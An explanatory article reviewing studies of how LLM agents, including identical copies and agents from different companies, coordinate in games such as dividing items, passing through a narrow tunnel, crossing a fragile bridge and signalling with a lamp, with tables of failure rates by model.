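One prompt in *DPBench* asked each agent to predict what its neighbours would do, which cut Gemini's deadlocks to one in 20 games. But in *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that copies of a model gain little from predicting each other, because an agent that simulates its own copy just repeats its own reasoning. If each copy predicts that the other will take the red ball, both take the blue one. Two people in a corridor get stuck in the same way, but copies are more likely to think alike.

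To test this, Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B, ten steps to collect eight items. In the "dividing" games, an agent could collect an item only if the other did not choose it in the same step. In the "meeting" games, both had to choose the same item. Agents that predicted each other finished 73 per cent of the dividing games, compared with 41 per cent for agents that chose the most useful action without predicting. In the meeting games, the predicting agents finished 87 per cent and the others 97 per cent. Prediction therefore helped the agents to choose different items, though not reliably, and made it harder for them to choose the same one.

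The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time in the meeting games, where the agents hardly needed them, but only about 30 per cent in the dividing games. Watching the partner didn't improve accuracy in the dividing games, which was 34 per cent on the first step, before there was anything to watch, and 31 per cent afterwards.

A short calculation shows what the copies are up against. Suppose two copies see the same scene and choose independently, each picking item k with probability p<sub>k</sub>. The chance that they choose the same item is

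p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + … + p<sub>K</sub>² ≥ 1/K

Two indistinguishable copies of a model choosing among eight items collide at least one time in eight, even if they spread their choices evenly. Their chance of collecting all eight in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 per cent, however capable the model is. This limit doesn't cap the success rates above, because the ten-step budget leaves room for some collisions.

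In Yuan and colleagues' own method, each agent has a distinct label. It works out how the whole team should divide the items, or whether all agents should choose the same one, and then takes the part assigned to its label. With the model's randomness switched off, agents that used this method but had identical descriptions finished 0.7 per cent of the dividing games. The labels "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7 per cent, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100. Labels help only if both agents draw the same conclusion from them. In a similar test, agents that had the labels but not the method finished none of the dividing games.

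Another test suggests that agents may appear to cooperate only because of how their options are presented. Agents that simply chose the most useful action finished 97 per cent of the meeting games, but none when one agent saw the list of items in reverse order. Each had been heading for the first item on its list, and the lists no longer matched. Agents using Yuan and colleagues' method still finished 93 per cent, down from 100, mainly because they could sort the names into an order of their own.

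The two papers conflict less on prediction than they seem to. When five agents compete for forks, one agent holding back at the right moment is enough to prevent the deadlock, so even poor predictions can help. The *DPBench* prompt also included an instruction to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab a fork, which is itself a coordination rule.

Pairing agents that run different models can also help, because they no longer reason identically. When one of the two predicting agents ran Gemma-4-26B, average success across dividing, meeting and mixed games rose from 71 to 84 per cent. With a weaker partner, it was 66 per cent. Yuan and colleagues' method reached 98 per cent or more in both cases, but they designed the test as well as the method. Its lead was smaller in Overcooked, an established cooking game, where it produced 1.67 times as many dishes as the simplest method and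 the best of the predicting agents produced 1.49 times as many.

### Programs that meet in a tunnel

Someone running several copies of a model can give them labels and a common rule, but agents from different companies may have neither. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests what happens when such agents meet. Some of its agents choose one move at a time, like those in the previous experiments. Others are "code agents", in which the model writes a program before the game and the program then plays without the model. The prompt told the models that their programs would play with programs written independently, possibly by other models.

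Two of the games resemble encounters in a corridor. One of them, the narrow tunnel, was inspired by a video of two Waymo cars each trying to let the other through a narrow passage. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five spaces and have to change places, but the middle space holds only one agent. They move at the same time, and if both try to enter the middle space, neither moves. The quickest solution takes six turns, with one agent waiting next to the middle space until the other has passed.

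In the fragile bridge, both agents start on the same side of a bridge five spaces long. They lose 1 point each turn. If both are on the bridge for two turns in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000. One of them has to cross first, and it doesn't matter which.

The models wrote programs with rules for which agent goes first, but the rules differed. One of Claude Opus 4.5's programs for the tunnel made the agent heading right wait, while one of GPT-5.2's gave that agent priority. Either rule works if both agents follow it, but the two programs fail together whichever end each starts from. If GPT's agent heads right and Claude's heads left, both try to go first and block each other on every turn. If they swap ends, both wait.

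Five models each wrote six programs. The table shows how often a pair of programs failed, meaning the bridge collapsed or the agents lost at least 20 points through delay. "Same model" means two programs that one model wrote on separate occasions.

| Author of the program | Tunnel, with itself | Tunnel, same model | Tunnel, other models | Bridge, with itself | Bridge, same model | Bridge, other models |
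|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 67% | 31% | 62% | 0% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% | 49% | 34% |

Programs written by GPT, Gemini and Grok almost never failed when paired with themselves or with other programs by the same model, but they failed more often with programs by other models. Claude's tunnel programs did worse still, because Claude chose different rules on different occasions. The 67 per cent figure is imprecise because each model had only three such pairs. Two of Claude's got stuck and, judging by their scores, stayed stuck for about 100 turns.

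Claude's bridge programs did the opposite, often failing when paired with identical copies but never when paired with one another. Perhaps small differences between programs broke ties that identical programs could not. GPT-5.2's programs had the lowest failure rate on the bridge when paired with unfamiliar programs. When both agents enter together, one of its programs steps back and tries again after a random delay, so the agents don't need to agree on who goes first.

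The paper tested agents that chose each move as they went using only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each paired with a copy of itself. In the tunnel, they failed in only 1 of 100 games. An agent that can see it is stuck can try something else, whereas a program can do so only if its author thought of it. On the bridge, where a collapse happens too quickly for anyone to correct it, GPT failed in 5 of 50 games and Grok in 7 of 50.

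### A signal with no agreed meaning

The error in reasoning is clearer in the paper's simplest game. Alice can see whether there is a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. Together they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp that Bob sees, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. If they have agreed what the lamp means, they should use it. If Bob is a stranger, Alice should remove the wall, because that guarantees a net gain of 5 points, while guessing averages 0.

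In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, recognised that it had no particular reason to prefer one meaning for the lamp, but reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that a lit lamp naturally means a dog. Programs failed in 51 per cent of games with programs written by other models, although every program worked with a copy of itself. Many models had matched the words in alphabetical order, pairing "cat" with "off" and "dog" with "on", but some paired them differently. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

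When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it paid to remove the wall in about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. In the other games it switched on the lamp whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the lamp. Knowing about the copy should have helped, because a copy might share the agent's idea of what is natural. But the agent behaved as though the two had a convention when it had not settled on one itself.

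A short instruction to reject any plan that relies on a convention or division of roles that could just as well be reversed helped most. With this in the prompt, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 removed the wall and scored 5 points in all 80 games, in every pairing. Examples of good coordination in other games were much less reliable. Developers would have to agree on the instruction beforehand, but they wouldn't need to know which games their agents would play.

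On the bridge the same instruction has a drawback, because one agent has to go first and any order could be reversed. When Grok chose its moves as it went, it failed in 7 of 50 games without the instruction, and its average score implies that nearly all of these were collapses. With the instruction there were no collapses, but it failed in 15 games because each agent waited for the other. A cautious robot makes the same trade when it freezes. Here the trade reduced the average loss from 150 points to 16, but only because a collapse loses as many points as 1,000 turns of delay. In games between programs written by different models, failures fell with the instruction from 18 to 12 per cent on the bridge and from 17 to 11 per cent in the tunnel, but both differences are within the margin of error.

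The paper also used software to search for a better instruction by trial and error. The best instruction from this search tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It modestly improved results when different models interacted.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

In a few of these experiments, partners meet repeatedly and could learn each other's habits. In one game, Alice and Bob play ten rounds of the lamp problem, with coloured levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the lamp. Paying every time earns 50 points, and a perfect signal earns 100. When the agents chose each move as they went, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points and two copies of Grok averaged 96, so they usually settled on a meaning for the signal. The instruction that worked well in a single round held both pairs to exactly 50, because it also rules out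 conventions formed during the game.

Programs averaged only 25 points when paired with programs written by other models. One common Grok program matches the square to the blue lever because both come first in the prompt. One common Gemini program matches the circle to the blue lever because both come first in the alphabet. When these two are paired, every guess is wrong and they lose 100 points in ten rounds. Both programs have access to the results of earlier rounds, but neither uses them to check its convention.

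Even a program designed to adapt can fail when paired with a copy of itself. In another game, two players score a point whenever they both pull the same lever out of five. Each sees the levers numbered differently, so they can't coordinate by both pulling number 1. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that if both players moved to the lever the other had just pulled, they would swap levers forever, which is the same fault as oscillation. One of its programs therefore starts with lever 1, moves to the partner's lever if that has a higher number, and otherwise stays.

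This rule doesn't break the symmetry. Each player numbers its own first lever 1, so if they start on different levers, each sees the partner on a higher number and they swap. Each then sees the partner on lever 1, which is lower than its own, so both stay for the rest of the game. They succeed only if their first levers happen to match, which has a one in five chance and gives an average of 2 points out of 10. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 with themselves and scored nothing in 79 per cent of games. With a DeepSeek program that always follows its partner, the same program coordinates from the third round at the latest, because it swaps once and then stays while DeepSeek's program moves to its lever.

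A longer game in *Theory of Scene* shows another risk of repetition. Five agents share a pasture that recovers if they take no more than half of it each round and is ruined if they take nearly everything. Yuan and colleagues ran this game for up to 120 rounds. Even with their method, half of the games had ended by round 12. In ordinary rounds the agents divided the half they could safely take, but eventually they divided the whole pasture, and doing so once was enough to ruin it.

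In all of these games, the agents adapt only within a single session. No developer retrains a model on the results and then returns it to play with partners that remember the old version. In June 2026, Tessera and colleagues released a benchmark that places agents in open-ended survival worlds, which is closer to living alongside others for a long time. But according to Yuan and colleagues, agents in benchmarks of this kind can talk to each other, so they don't have to coordinate only by watching each other.

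### Protocol or model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. They use "protocol" to mean everything around the model, including the order of moves, the messages and the rules in the prompt. The fork experiments support part of this conclusion, since Gemini went from 90 per cent deadlock to none without any change to the model. The limit on how well two indistinguishable copies can divide items also comes from the situation, so a better model could not remove it.

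But GPT-5.2 and Gemini had very different deadlock rates under the same protocol, and only Claude and Grok waited until their games ended. Those differences come from the models. The new instructions and extra message rounds also worked only because Gemini followed them, and no other model received them.

Whether an agent recognises that no convention exists also depends on the model, and newer models are not reliably better at it. The table shows how often three models playing Alice paid to remove the wall when given different amounts of reasoning.

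| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, especially Claude. But the older GPT-5.2 had paid about 75 per cent of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B had paid more than 95 per cent of the time when it saw a dog. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because the model became more likely to imagine a convention that its partner would share. A low figure in the table isn't necessarily a mistake if the partner is a copy. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, coordinated well with itself because it always used the lamp to mean a cat. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best current agents may play differently.

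Yuan and colleagues separated the two influences most clearly, by repeating their collecting games with four models from three families. Average success ranged from 45 to 84 per cent across the models when the agents simply chose the most useful action, and from 98 to 100 per cent when they used the shared method for dividing the work. In these games, the choice of model made a large difference only when the agents lacked a common rule they could follow.
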